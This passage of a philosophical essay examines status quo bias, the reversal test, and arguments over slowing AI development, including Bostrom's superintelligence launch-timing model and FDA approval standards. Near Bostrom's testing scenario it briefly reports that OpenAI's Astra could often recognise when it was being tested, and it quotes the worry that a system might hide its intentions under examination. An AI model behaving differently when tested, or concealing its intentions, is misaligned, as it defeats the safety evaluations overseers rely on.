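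For intelligence, the reversed question is whether lowering everyone's intelligence by some safe method would be good. Most people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it. Together, these positions imply that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that any small change, up or down, makes things worse.

A continuous quantity can take many values, and usually only a few of them are local optima. The table lists invented average intelligence scores, with the present average at 100, and an invented measure of how good the overall consequences of each would be.

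| Average intelligence | Value of the consequences | Ten-point change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | Raise |
| 80 | 40 | None |
| 90 | 35 | Raise or lower |
| 100 (present) | 50 | Raise |
| 110 | 65 | Raise |
| 120 | 80 | None |
| 130 | 45 | Lower |

Only 80 and 120 are local optima. If the table listed every whole number from 70 to 130, and the consequences changed steadily between the values shown, these would still be the only two among 61 values. A society whose level was set by chance would have about a 3% chance of being at one of them. Someone in the society in the table who opposes both a rise and a fall of ten points is right about the fall and wrong about the rise. Nobody can see these figures for a real society, so the test can only show that a claim to be at one of these rare points needs support.

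The argument is weaker if something has steered the quantity towards its best value. Kahane and Savulescu (2015), in *Normal Human Variation*, think this is unlikely for most human capacities. Evolution, the environment and social pressure largely determine the natural level of a capacity, and none of these is directed at what people value. They add that the level need not be random, but that people could often do significantly better by choosing it themselves.

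Other quantities are chosen. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the test with a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. People who oppose both 70 and 50 have to explain why 60 is best. If officials chose 60 after comparing accidents and journey times at several speeds, it is easy to explain why raising and lowering the limit could both make things worse. If they copied the figure from a neighbouring country, the suspicion of bias remains.

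### Four ways of defending the present value

A person can have good reasons to reject change in both directions. Bostrom and Ord consider four arguments that opponents of raising intelligence might use.

The argument from evolutionary adaptation is that natural selection has already found the best value for a trait. It works well for the size of the heart relative to the body, since people with badly proportioned hearts would have left fewer descendants. Anyone who extends it to another trait must show that the trait has the same role now as in prehistoric times, that its costs and benefits have not changed, and that evolution had enough time to find the best value. They must also show that what was best for reproduction is best for human well-being.

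Bostrom and Ord think intelligence does not meet these conditions. Reading, arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material matter far more now than they did on the savannah. A bigger brain needs more food, and a bigger head once made birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesarean sections. Some useful traits may require several mutations at once, which may never have occurred together. Evolution favours whatever spreads genes, which may have included a capacity for cheating and cruelty.

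The argument from transition costs can justify keeping the present value even if another would be better. Few people doubt that the metric system is superior to American units, yet the United States might reasonably keep its units if switching isn't worth the cost. Someone who uses this argument must show that the costs of changing exceed the benefits. After a rise in intelligence, schools might have to rewrite their curricula, game designers might have to make games harder, and some parents might struggle with children much cleverer than themselves. Bostrom and Ord reply that these costs occur once while the benefits are permanent, and that schools often rewrite curricula for trivial reasons. They admit that nobody could list every cost and weigh it exactly, so the answer can still be affected by intuition, and therefore by status quo bias.

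Someone who makes the argument from risk also accepts that a better value may exist, but fears that a change will miss it and make things much worse. They must show that the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, exceed the possible gains weighted the same way. Suppose a treatment has a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm and a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good. The expected harm is 5 units and the expected good is 9, so the treatment is worth having on average. If the good were only 5 units, the expected good would be 4.5 and it would be better to leave things alone. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, so uncertainty alone does not favour the status quo. A change can also turn out better than expected.

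Bostrom and Ord argue that even if a responsible decision maker should give losses extra weight, that person must also count the dangers of leaving human intelligence as it is. More intelligent people might be better at stopping pandemics, or at noticing threats to civilisation that nobody yet understands. Bostrom and Ord also suspect that people find the dangers of enhancement easier to picture than its benefits.

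The wording of a choice can also change how people respond to risk. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When they described the same programme as leaving 400 people to die, only 22% chose it. Someone who rejects a change because of its risks may therefore be responding partly to a description that presents those risks as losses.

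To show how badly people might underestimate the gains from greater intelligence, Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of modern humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, science or humour. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) accepts that the tribe would live longer but finds no good reason to think that they would be happier, since people in some pre-industrial societies appear to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. He also doubts that any treatment could make people less selfish and parochial, so greater intelligence might serve the same motives. Happiness is not the only good that intelligence brings, but these doubts make the gains less certain than the example suggests.

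According to person-affecting ethics, outcomes should be judged by how they affect people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, ensuring that more intelligent people are born does not in itself benefit anyone. An opponent of enhancement must then show that people who exist anyway would gain nothing either. Bostrom and Ord point out that a more intelligent younger generation might give present people better care in old age, more wealth and more cures. Almost everyone would also think it wrong to select embryos with disorders that cause severe cognitive disability, and whatever explains that judgement may also be a reason to select for higher intelligence.

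The argument is weaker still for treatments that adults could take themselves. Nobody would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, so it would be odd if becoming slightly more intelligent were no benefit. A very large increase might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person who existed before. Bostrom and Ord compare this with childhood, when people change enormously but nobody regrets growing up.

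### The double reversal test

The double reversal test is for people who have answered the reversal test with reasons such as transition costs or risk. Bostrom and Ord ask them for an overall judgement, rather than examining each reason, about a story in which doing nothing would not keep the parameter at its present value.

In a thought experiment, a hazardous chemical enters the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other water, and it causes mild brain damage in everyone. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by exactly enough to offset the damage. Most people would say the population should take the therapy, which keeps its intelligence where it was.

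Many years later the chemical is about to vanish from the water. The brain damage will gradually heal, but the effect of the therapy is permanent, so everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the poisoning. The population could prevent this by pouring more poison into the water or by having minor brain surgery. Most people would think either option absurd.

Leaving the water alone has the same result as giving the therapy to a population that never drank the poison. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who thinks it good to take the therapy, and bad to undo its effect later, has a strong initial reason to favour the therapy even without the poison.

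| Situation | Average if people do nothing | Average if people act |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical enters the water | 95 | 100, through the therapy |
| The chemical vanishes years later | 105 | 100, through new brain damage |
| The water is always clean | 100 | 105, through the therapy |

"Status quo" can mean the current value of a quantity or the result of not intervening. The post on Philosophical Disquisitions calls these the average value conception and the default position conception. With clean water, both are 100, so a person who wants to stay at 100 cannot tell which one she prefers. When the poison arrives, the current value is still 100 but the default is 95. When the poison vanishes, the current value is 100 but the default is 105.

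Someone who wanted to keep intelligence at its current level would take the therapy and later poison the water again. Someone who always preferred the default would refuse the therapy and later leave the water alone. Most people take the therapy and leave the water alone, so neither idea of the status quo explains both choices, but a preference for higher intelligence does. Bostrom and Ord suspect that people who make these choices but reject the therapy when the water is clean do so because it departs from both the current level and the default.

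Most of the reasons people give against enhancement also apply when the poison vanishes. Schools would have to adjust to cleverer pupils, and nobody could be sure of the long-term consequences. A person who still thinks it wrong to hold intelligence down has decided that those reasons are not strong enough to justify it.

Bostrom and Ord consider the objection that direct enhancement would set a precedent for further increases in intelligence, whereas therapy against a poison would not. They reply by imagining a series of poisonings. Each time, people take a therapy to offset the damage, and intelligence rises when the poison later disappears. After enough rounds, average intelligence is far above today's. They ask at which round people should refuse the therapy or keep the poison. An opponent of enhancement who cannot name one has to explain why the same sequence of increases would be harmful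 if people chose it directly.

The double reversal test does not always favour change. Bostrom and Ord imagine a treatment that makes everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's present heights, and nobody would gain much from the extra inches. If something threatened to make people shorter, they might sensibly take growth hormone. If the threat then passed, they might just as sensibly stop taking it, to avoid growing taller than before. The disruption caused by a change in either direction is a good reason to keep heights as they are.

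Transition costs nevertheless cause trouble for the double test. The philosopher Christian Weidemann wrote in a 2009 book chapter that the test is sometimes useful but can confuse the issue, because a practical decision may depend on how transition costs weigh against benefits. Suppose that a fall from 100 to 95 does 4 units of harm, a rise from 100 to 105 does 2 units of good, and the therapy has a transition cost of 3 units. When the poison arrives, the population should take the therapy, since 3 is less than 4. When the poison vanishes, it should accept the rise, which has no further transition cost. But a population with clean water would accept 3 units of harm for only 2 units of good. A person could therefore answer both questions about the poison as Bostrom and Ord expect and still, without bias, reject the therapy when the water is clean.

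This difficulty concerns only the cost of the therapy itself, because society would have to adjust to higher intelligence with or without the poison. Bostrom and Ord assume that the therapy is affordable and its benefits permanent, in which case its price should matter little. Weidemann's objection is much stronger for a change that is expensive and brings a modest gain.

The situations also differ in which outcome requires action. When the poison vanishes, higher intelligence results from doing nothing, and lower intelligence requires someone to damage people's brains. With clean water, higher intelligence requires an intervention. A person who thinks it worse to do harm than to allow it may therefore refuse to damage brains without thinking that 105 is a better average than 100. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the distinction between acting and allowing may separate the two situations,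 but they say it is very hard to find a decisive difference in the consequences. If the distinction has no moral weight, the refusal may reflect omission bias. In that case, anyone who applied the double test would misread the refusal as a sign that status quo bias explains the person's opposition to the therapy when the water is clean.

### What Bostrom and Ord concede

Both tests deal only with consequences. Bostrom and Ord set aside the possibility that some acts are wrong even when their results are good, and the possibility that a good state of affairs is worth less if people reached it by wrongdoing. For instance, some opponents of genetic enhancement call it a tyranny of the living over the unborn. The tests cannot determine whether that is so, but they can help check any claims about consequences in the objection.

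The shorter test also has less force when the proposed changes are large, because a large change can overshoot a better level in between. In the first table, a fall of 30 points would reduce the value of the consequences from 50 to 30, and a rise of 30 points would reduce it to 45. Someone who opposes both changes is right, even though 100 is not a local optimum and a rise of 10 or 20 points would help. Rejecting two drastic reforms may therefore need no explanation, but rejecting every small step in both directions does.

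Someone who wants to move the quantity in the opposite direction can also pass the reversal test. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should remain "open to the unbidden", accepting children whose traits they did not choose. The reversed question is whether parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they have today. Sandel seems to say yes, so Bostrom and Ord grant that his view may pass. Similarly, someone who opposes faster AI development and wants it slower than it is now doesn't need to defend a preference for the present pace.

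In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people who lived them. It then asked whether medicine had already gone too far and ought to reverse some of the past century's gains. The council said it did not favour this, but did not regard the present lifespan as ideal either. Bostrom and Ord object that it then dropped the subject without explaining why both a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would be worse.

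Equality can make a person's present level of intelligence a real local optimum. If everyone in a group is equally well off, making one member more or less intelligent creates inequality. This reasoning does not cover privileged people, since lowering their intelligence would reduce inequality. Bostrom and Ord therefore ask those who oppose an enhancement that only the rich could afford whether it would be good for the rich to suffer slight brain damage.

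*The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, a thesis that attempts to meet the challenge, relies on this worry about access. Its author accepts that greater intelligence could benefit the person who has it, but argues that unequal access would probably cause serious injustice to those who could not afford it. This is a specific reason that does not depend on attachment to the present level of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether the same argument would have counted against teaching anyone to read when schools taught only elites, since few people would say that teaching nobody would have been better. They also suggest providing the treatment cheaply through public health care. The objection would then apply only where governments could not or would not do so.

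### What the critics dispute

Clarke thinks the reversal test should be described differently, with a clearer account of the burden of proof it creates. Someone who rejects both changes and cannot explain why may still have judged soundly, or may have made an error other than status quo bias. Even clear proof of status quo bias would show only that she had reached her opinion badly, and the opinion could still be true. Bostrom and Ord cautiously describe the test as giving "reason to suspect" a bias, but they go further when they infer that a judgement which changes after the test must have been biased before it.

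Clarke also argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook a way to meet the burden. Bostrom and Ord present their four arguments as the best they could find for their opponents, so adding another would not refute the test. For example, a defender of the status quo might hold that valuable things that already exist deserve some preference over better replacements. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) discuss this view, held by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*.

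Bostrom and Ord say that the test can in principle be applied to any proposed change in a continuous quantity, although its usefulness varies. Clarke thinks it is useful in fewer cases than they recognise. The examples of height and the speed limit give his view some support, because in both there is an obvious defence of the present value. He also notes that no philosopher appeared to have applied the double reversal test in a published article or book in the ten years between its invention and his writing.

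Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, objects to the whole approach in *If and Then* (2007). He criticises writers who start with a merely possible technology and end up treating it as something that demands attention now. He thinks Bostrom and Ord reverse the normal burden of proof. In his view, people who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, whereas Bostrom and Ord expect people who are unmoved by an imaginary treatment to raise intelligence to show that they are not biased. He compares this with creationists who demand equal standing for their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

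Clarke rejects the comparison because creationists want to escape a burden that the evidence for evolution places on them, and there is no similarly strong evidence that opposition to enhancement is right. But Nordmann has a point about priorities. A person can apply the reversal test to a treatment without believing that anyone will ever develop it. In that case, the result gives her no reason to spend money or time on the treatment.

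Nordmann also accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing enhancement. This seems to conflict with their paper, which allows people to oppose enhancement because of transition costs or risk without believing that the present level is best. Nordmann admits that the criticism does not apply straightforwardly to the double reversal test.

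His deeper complaint is that they treat a human being as a set of separate parameters, each of which someone could adjust to its optimum. In his view, human beings live in a particular history and have to judge proposals from within it. This is partly true even on Bostrom and Ord's own terms. Traits and institutions adapt to one another, as buildings do to the height of the people who use them, so changing one thing alone may do harm that changing several together would not. The test can allow for this, because it concerns the overall consequences of a change. But a person using it has to choose which quantity to vary and what to hold fixed, and the test doesn't specify how to make that choice.

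The reversal test also does not protect against the opposite error. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, calls the various causes of unwarranted optimism about science and technology "progress bias" and thinks they may be as strong as status quo bias. A person who welcomes every increase in intelligence merely because it is new would call a decrease bad, and so would never have to defend the present level. Hofmann proposes a separate test for progress bias.

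## The case that wanting slower AI reflects bias

People who want faster AI development sometimes accuse those who want it slower of discounting the deaths of patients who wait for a cure, because no identifiable person causes those deaths. This charge of omission bias resembles Ritov and Baron's interpretation of their vaccination experiments.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Netscape, wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that a blocked AI system would have prevented "a form of murder", Fortune (2023) reported. His examples were deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, according to TechRadar.

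"Murder" is the wrong word even if there is no moral difference between acts and omissions. A murderer intends the death, whereas a voter who supports slower AI may foresee that some patients will die waiting without wanting any of them to die. A commentary in Fortune (2023) raised a different objection, about the lives that AI could end. If slowing down prevented a large accident, it could save more lives than were lost to the delay, so a slowdown would not necessarily lead to more deaths overall.

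Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, makes a more careful version of the charge. He thinks a cancer patient who dies because someone blocked a cure has been harmed, even if the cure is called a forgone benefit. In 2026 he wrote that people worried about an AI catastrophe tend not to give this harm serious weight because they find it uncomfortable to acknowledge. This discomfort is not quite the same as omission bias, because a person who avoids unpleasant facts might also avoid thinking about deaths she caused directly. Barnett also does not treat all omissions like acts. He thinks it matters for blame whether a government forcibly stops medical progress or a scientist merely declines to contribute.

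He has supported the charge with a calculation. Suppose launching superintelligence has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve that risk. About 68 million people a year would die during the pause, or 680 million in all, about 8.3% of the people now alive. The pause would lower each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by only one percentage point. Even if a two-year pause were enough to halve the risk, about 1.7% of the population would die during it.

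The calculation assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented all these deaths from the first day. New treatments need trials and then time to reach patients, so a pause would lead to fewer deaths than the calculation implies. The result also depends on the size of the risk. If a ten-year pause cut the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, it would lower each person's risk of dying in one by ten percentage points and raise their risk of dying from causes AI could have prevented by at most 8.3 points, so the same reasoning would favour pausing.

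Few writers name a specific bias, but *Red teaming existential risk from AI* attributes public aversion to new technology to status quo bias and a dislike of uncertainty. Its evidence includes a 2023 survey in which more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and similar public scepticism about nuclear fission and genetic engineering. But the worried respondents may have had good reasons, which the survey did not ask for. People who oppose several new technologies may share a bias, or may have noticed that companies tend to understate the dangers of what they sell.

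### Launching now or never

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the harm from delay. He argues against the assumption that humanity is safe as long as nobody builds superintelligence, though he does not say that people who want slower AI are biased. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects the danger from other powerful technologies to grow. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, who will die without an operation but might do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which some writers use.

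Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view and in practice counts only the people alive now. Critics who give weight to future generations, or who think people must consent to such a risk, can therefore reject his conclusions without disputing his arithmetic.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today have 40 years left on average. This is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, and the median age, a little over 30. After a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

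If the probability of catastrophe is x, launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life. This is more than the 40 years they would expect without launching whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. On these assumptions, an immediate launch increases life expectancy even if it will very probably kill everyone.

The 97% figure depends on superintelligence raising average remaining life to 1,400 years. If it raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk of death would be 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But he admits that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. People who would refuse it value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth, and would not accept a risk of death anywhere near 97%.

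The comparison with never launching also has little bearing on most proposals for slower AI. Amodei, for instance, wants an extra year or two. Judging his proposal requires knowing how much safer a later launch would be.

### When to launch

In a further model, Bostrom lets the launch wait while researchers make the system safer. The date that gives people alive now the most expected years of life is:

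t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- t* is the number of years to wait before launching.
- p₀ is the catastrophe probability if the launch happened today.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that probability. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, then r = −ln(1 − g). For example, g = 10% gives r = 0.105.
- m₀ is the mortality hazard, the chance per year that a living person dies, before the launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 0.025, to match 40 remaining years.
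- m₁ is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.000714.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

The formula follows from adding up people's expected years of life. The total includes the years they live during the wait, which some of them don't survive. The survivors then get 1,400 more years on average if the launch succeeds and none if it fails. Waiting helps as long as the fall in risk is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the probability of catastrophe has dropped to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is 18.6% if research removes a tenth of the risk each year. At that level, another year of research lowers the risk by a little under two percentage points, but about 2% of the population die during that year who would have survived a launch.

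Three cases show how the starting risk changes the answer when g is 10%:

- If the starting risk is 5%, the expression in brackets is 0.05 × 0.1304/0.0243, or about 0.27. This is less than 1, so the best choice is to launch now.
- If the starting risk is 20%, the expression is about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives about 0.7 years, or eight months.
- If the starting risk is 50%, the expression is about 2.68 and its logarithm is 0.99, so the best wait is about 9.4 years.

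Whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the launch happens when the probability of catastrophe has fallen to 18.6%, which takes longer from the higher starting risk. Someone who follows the formula therefore accepts a nearly one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best wait. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of it a year, it is best to launch now, since waiting barely reduces the risk. The best wait is 9.4 years if research removes 10% a year, but only 3.9 years at 50%, because most of the risk is soon gone. The longest waits come with a high starting risk and fairly slow progress. Bostrom concludes that outside this range, delays should usually be modest.

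These examples weaken the claim that wanting slower AI generally reflects bias. Two people could both accept the formula, care equally about patients who die waiting, and still disagree by nine years about how long to delay AI because one puts the present risk at 5% and the other at 50%. To show that the second person is biased, a critic would have to show that bias produced her estimate, or that she would still want the delay if she believed the risk was 5%.

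### How many people die while the world waits

Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which is too high for the first years of a delay. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. He does not calculate how the lower rate would change the best launch date. The figures in the last column below come from simple arithmetic with his formula, again assuming that research removes 10% of the risk each year.

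| Starting catastrophe probability | Best wait if 2.5% of people die each year | Best wait if 0.76% of people die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

With the lower death rate, the best time to launch is when the probability of catastrophe has fallen to about 6%, instead of 18.6%. Fewer people die during each year of waiting, so a smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify another year.

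The lower rate is not quite right either. If 0.76% of people died every year forever, the average person now alive would have about 130 years left. The present rate is low because much of the world's population is young, and it will rise among people now alive as they age. Their yearly risk of death will eventually pass 2.5%, which brings their average remaining life down to about 40 years.

The true answer therefore lies between the two columns. For a wait of a few years it should be closer to the last column, since people will not have aged much by then. If the hazard among people now alive reached 1% a year after about nine years, the best wait in the middle case would be a little under nine years. This rough estimate suggests that the launch date given by Bostrom's model is years too early, even if one accepts the model's other assumptions and its person-affecting view.

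The correction does not affect his main objection to treating the baseline as safe. About 62 million people die each year, and a delay that does not reduce the probability of catastrophe still results in the deaths of people superintelligence would have saved.

### Whose death rate, and how good a future

Individuals also differ widely from the average. A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country has a yearly hazard of about 0.07%, the rate the model assumes after a successful launch. In terms of survival, she gains nothing from a launch this year and could wait for the risk of catastrophe to fall. For a seriously ill person with a hazard of 20% a year, the same formula favours launching once the probability of catastrophe falls to about 65%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable and secure people. He adds that giving extra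 weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward.

Healthy people who want to slow AI may be underestimating the harm of delay, which falls mostly on others. Or they may be judging their own interests accurately, which would be selfish but not biased. Concern for relatives doesn't clearly favor either side, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

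The best launch date also depends on how much people value distant years. If they discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula rises from 0.7 years to 2.6 for a starting risk of 20%. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, it is best to launch at once. With both changes and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 6.7 years. With the same discounting and rate of safety progress, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34%. Above that level, people do better by waiting to improve their chance of reaching that future.

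Bostrom also allows for people who value each additional year of life less than the one before. This makes the best delay longer and an immediate launch best in fewer cases, but he finds that it does not radically change the overall results.

A medical breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a launch, since most people alive now could expect to live that long. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, but does not estimate its probability. This gap matters because, if Rodriguez is right that present models could transform medicine, people would lose less by waiting for stronger ones.

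### Developing quickly and pausing late

The formula treats launch as possible today, but nobody has yet built superintelligence, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two periods. Developers first work towards a system capable enough to launch, then decide how long to hold it back. He assumes that safety research goes much faster once the system exists, because researchers can probe it, restrict it and use it to help with their work. In his model, progress is very rapid for some weeks or months and still fast for about a year, then slows over several years until only difficult research problems remain.

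In this version, the best plan for many combinations of starting risk and research speed includes a pause of months or a few years once the system exists. With a longer pause, deaths and discounting outweigh the further gain in safety.

Bostrom then lets the decision maker choose the length of both periods, including by speeding up the first. In many of his scenarios, the best launch date is earlier than it would have been without intervention. In one, developers would normally need five years to build the system, but for some starting levels of risk the best launch comes after 1.3 years. In other scenarios, developers should build the system quickly and then pause before launching it, so that they reach the period of fast safety research sooner. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

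This advice separates the pace of AI development from the speed of deployment, so someone who follows it would support faster progress in capability but oppose an early release. Musk's suggestion that companies withhold new capabilities from the public is similar, but it does not include speeding up research. Amodei thinks extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, and his reasoning is much like Bostrom's. The two may disagree mainly about whether AI has already reached the stage at which a delay is worthwhile.

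The advice depends on the assumption that safety research speeds up when the system appears. If the most dangerous period begins while developers are still building the system, for example because they use it to design its successors, hurrying through that period could raise the risk. Bostrom mentions a related danger, that systems just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make biological weapons or set off a major war, and he takes this as a reason to keep the later pause short.

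Bostrom also examines what happens when developers do not know how dangerous their system is. They begin by giving equal weight to seven possible risks, from 1% to 99%, and run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. Developers who launch when the tests go well, and continue working when they go badly, do better than developers who fix a launch date in advance. As Bostrom acknowledges, the benefit depends on decision makers acting on the results. It also depends on the tests showing how the system would behave in use, and OpenAI's Astra could often recognise when it was being tested. If a dangerous system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, developers may learn very little from a run of passes.

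Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date of superintelligence and an attempt to change it could backfire. His work supports one part of the charge of bias, that people die as a result of waiting, but it provides no evidence about why people want to wait.

### Drug approval and the price of delay

Drug regulators can harm patients by acting too soon or by waiting too long. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that does not work, patients suffer its side effects and miss better treatment, while rejecting a drug that works leads to deaths it could have prevented. The usual standard in clinical trials allows at most a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that has no effect.

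Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 50 work, in trials that detect a working drug 80% of the time. With the 2.5% standard, the regulator approves about one useless drug and rejects ten good ones. If it allowed a 28% chance of approving a useless drug, using the same trials, it would approve about 14 useless drugs and reject about one good one. The looser standard is better if rejecting a good drug does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one.

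Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, made this kind of comparison for real diseases. They used data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate how serious each kind of mistake would be, then chose the standard that would minimise the expected harm from both. A 2015 working paper of the same title by Montazerhodjat and Lo put the best standard for pancreatic cancer, which then had no effective therapy, at 27.9%. The usual 2.5% was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer, but too lax for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

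Andrew Lo, an economist, said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017) that regulators should accept far more false approvals for certain cancers that are hard to treat and have no current therapies. He also argued that this would encourage companies to develop drugs for them.

The results support the claim that a careful institution can misjudge the harm of delay, including where delay is deadliest. They are weaker evidence of omission bias. A regulator that feared causing harm more than allowing it would probably be too strict for every disease, yet the study found that the actual regulator was too lax for prostate cancer. The conventional figure of 2.5% is a more obvious explanation, since one number cannot suit diseases that differ so much. If officials keep it mainly because it is customary, that might be status quo bias. But they may also value a uniform rule because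 companies can plan around it and lobbyists find it harder to weaken.

The FDA has since become more open to Bayesian methods, though not to the study's main recommendation. These methods combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the probability that a drug works. The agency issued guidance on using them for medical devices in 2010 but did not do so for drugs until 2026, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The new guidance mainly concerns trials meant to show that drugs are safe and effective, and it is not legally binding. The first trial design it proposes is still calibrated to the conventional rate of false approvals, as a blog commentary, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), notes with some disappointment. A regulator can therefore adopt Bayesian methods without letting the standard vary with how deadly the disease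 is.

The study's reasoning does not automatically favour launching superintelligence sooner. Pancreatic cancer drugs call for a lax standard because patients have little to lose from a useless drug and much to gain from a good one. Superintelligence might cure fatal diseases, which also argues for a lax standard, but a wrong approval could kill everyone, including people in perfect health. Regulators can also withdraw a bad drug, whereas they may not be able to withdraw a superintelligence. The study is most useful to critics of delay as a reminder that a strict standard has victims, and that somebody should estimate how many.

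### Whether a pause would ever end

Status quo bias could also affect judgements about a pause after it begins. Barnett argued in 2023 that people might grow used to a pause on advanced AI and keep extending it. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

Barnett gives examples of how this could happen. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, as many have done with human cloning. They could also extend a temporary measure. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its plants. Or they could allow a technology in principle but regulate it so strictly that hardly anyone uses it. He thinks this has happened to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since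 1990.

He thinks AI might be especially prone to this because regulators could demand proof that a system is safe. He doubts that anyone could provide such proof within decades, since a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving during a pause, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in capability. The longer the pause, the bigger the jump and the more reluctant governments would be to allow it. He suggests that over centuries people might come to see the absence of technological progress as natural and desirable.

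Bostrom lists a similar outcome among the ways a pause could go wrong. One cause he considers is caring much more about immediate consequences than distant ones. The people in charge might postpone a launch each time the date arrived, just as a swimmer beside cold water may sincerely plan to get in but put it off every minute. Even without this tendency, the delays could continue if the leaders were always fairly young and healthy, because each new group would have the same reason to wait a few more decades.

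Barnett's argument could hold even if the people who want slower AI are not biased now. Someone could support a pause for excellent reasons, and other people's attachment to it could still keep it in place after those reasons no longer applied. She would therefore have to count the chance of a permanent ban as a reason against a temporary one.

The size of that loss is uncertain, because Barnett's examples are mixed. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and the 2014 moratorium on experiments to make viruses more dangerous was also short. He counts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium as one that became permanent, since a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, so the moratorium had already collapsed when governments decided on the treaty. A few cases chosen as illustrations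 cannot show how often temporary bans persist, and his range of 10% to 50% is a personal estimate.

A policy can also persist for reasons other than bias. Many Germans opposed nuclear power long before 2011, and the government may have closed the plants because voters wanted it to. If researchers still could not make superintelligence safe after ten years of a ban, a government that extended the ban would be responding to the original danger. Barnett's argument is strongest when a ban remains after the danger has passed.

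Inertia can also protect the present pace. If people tend to keep whatever rules they have, governments without limits on AI will be slow to introduce them, even when the evidence supports them. The worry that a pause might become entrenched also applies to rapid AI progress, which may be hard to slow once industries and armies depend on it.

The design of a pause could reduce the danger. In Ritov and Baron's experiments, a preference for inaction affected choices more than an attachment to the existing state. If a law expires after a year unless legislators vote to renew it, inaction ends the pause, so the same preference would work in favour of resuming development. A time limit is no guarantee, since the original German moratorium had one, but it does at least force somebody to make the case for continuing the pause.

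Bostrom thinks that rivalry between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, and that a pause by a leading company would end when competitors caught up. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad powers over timing. Barnett's warning is therefore a weak objection to OpenAI's halt of a few weeks in 2026, but a much stronger one to the Future of Life Institute's open-ended prohibition, which would need worldwide enforcement to work.

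## The case that wanting slower AI rests on the risks

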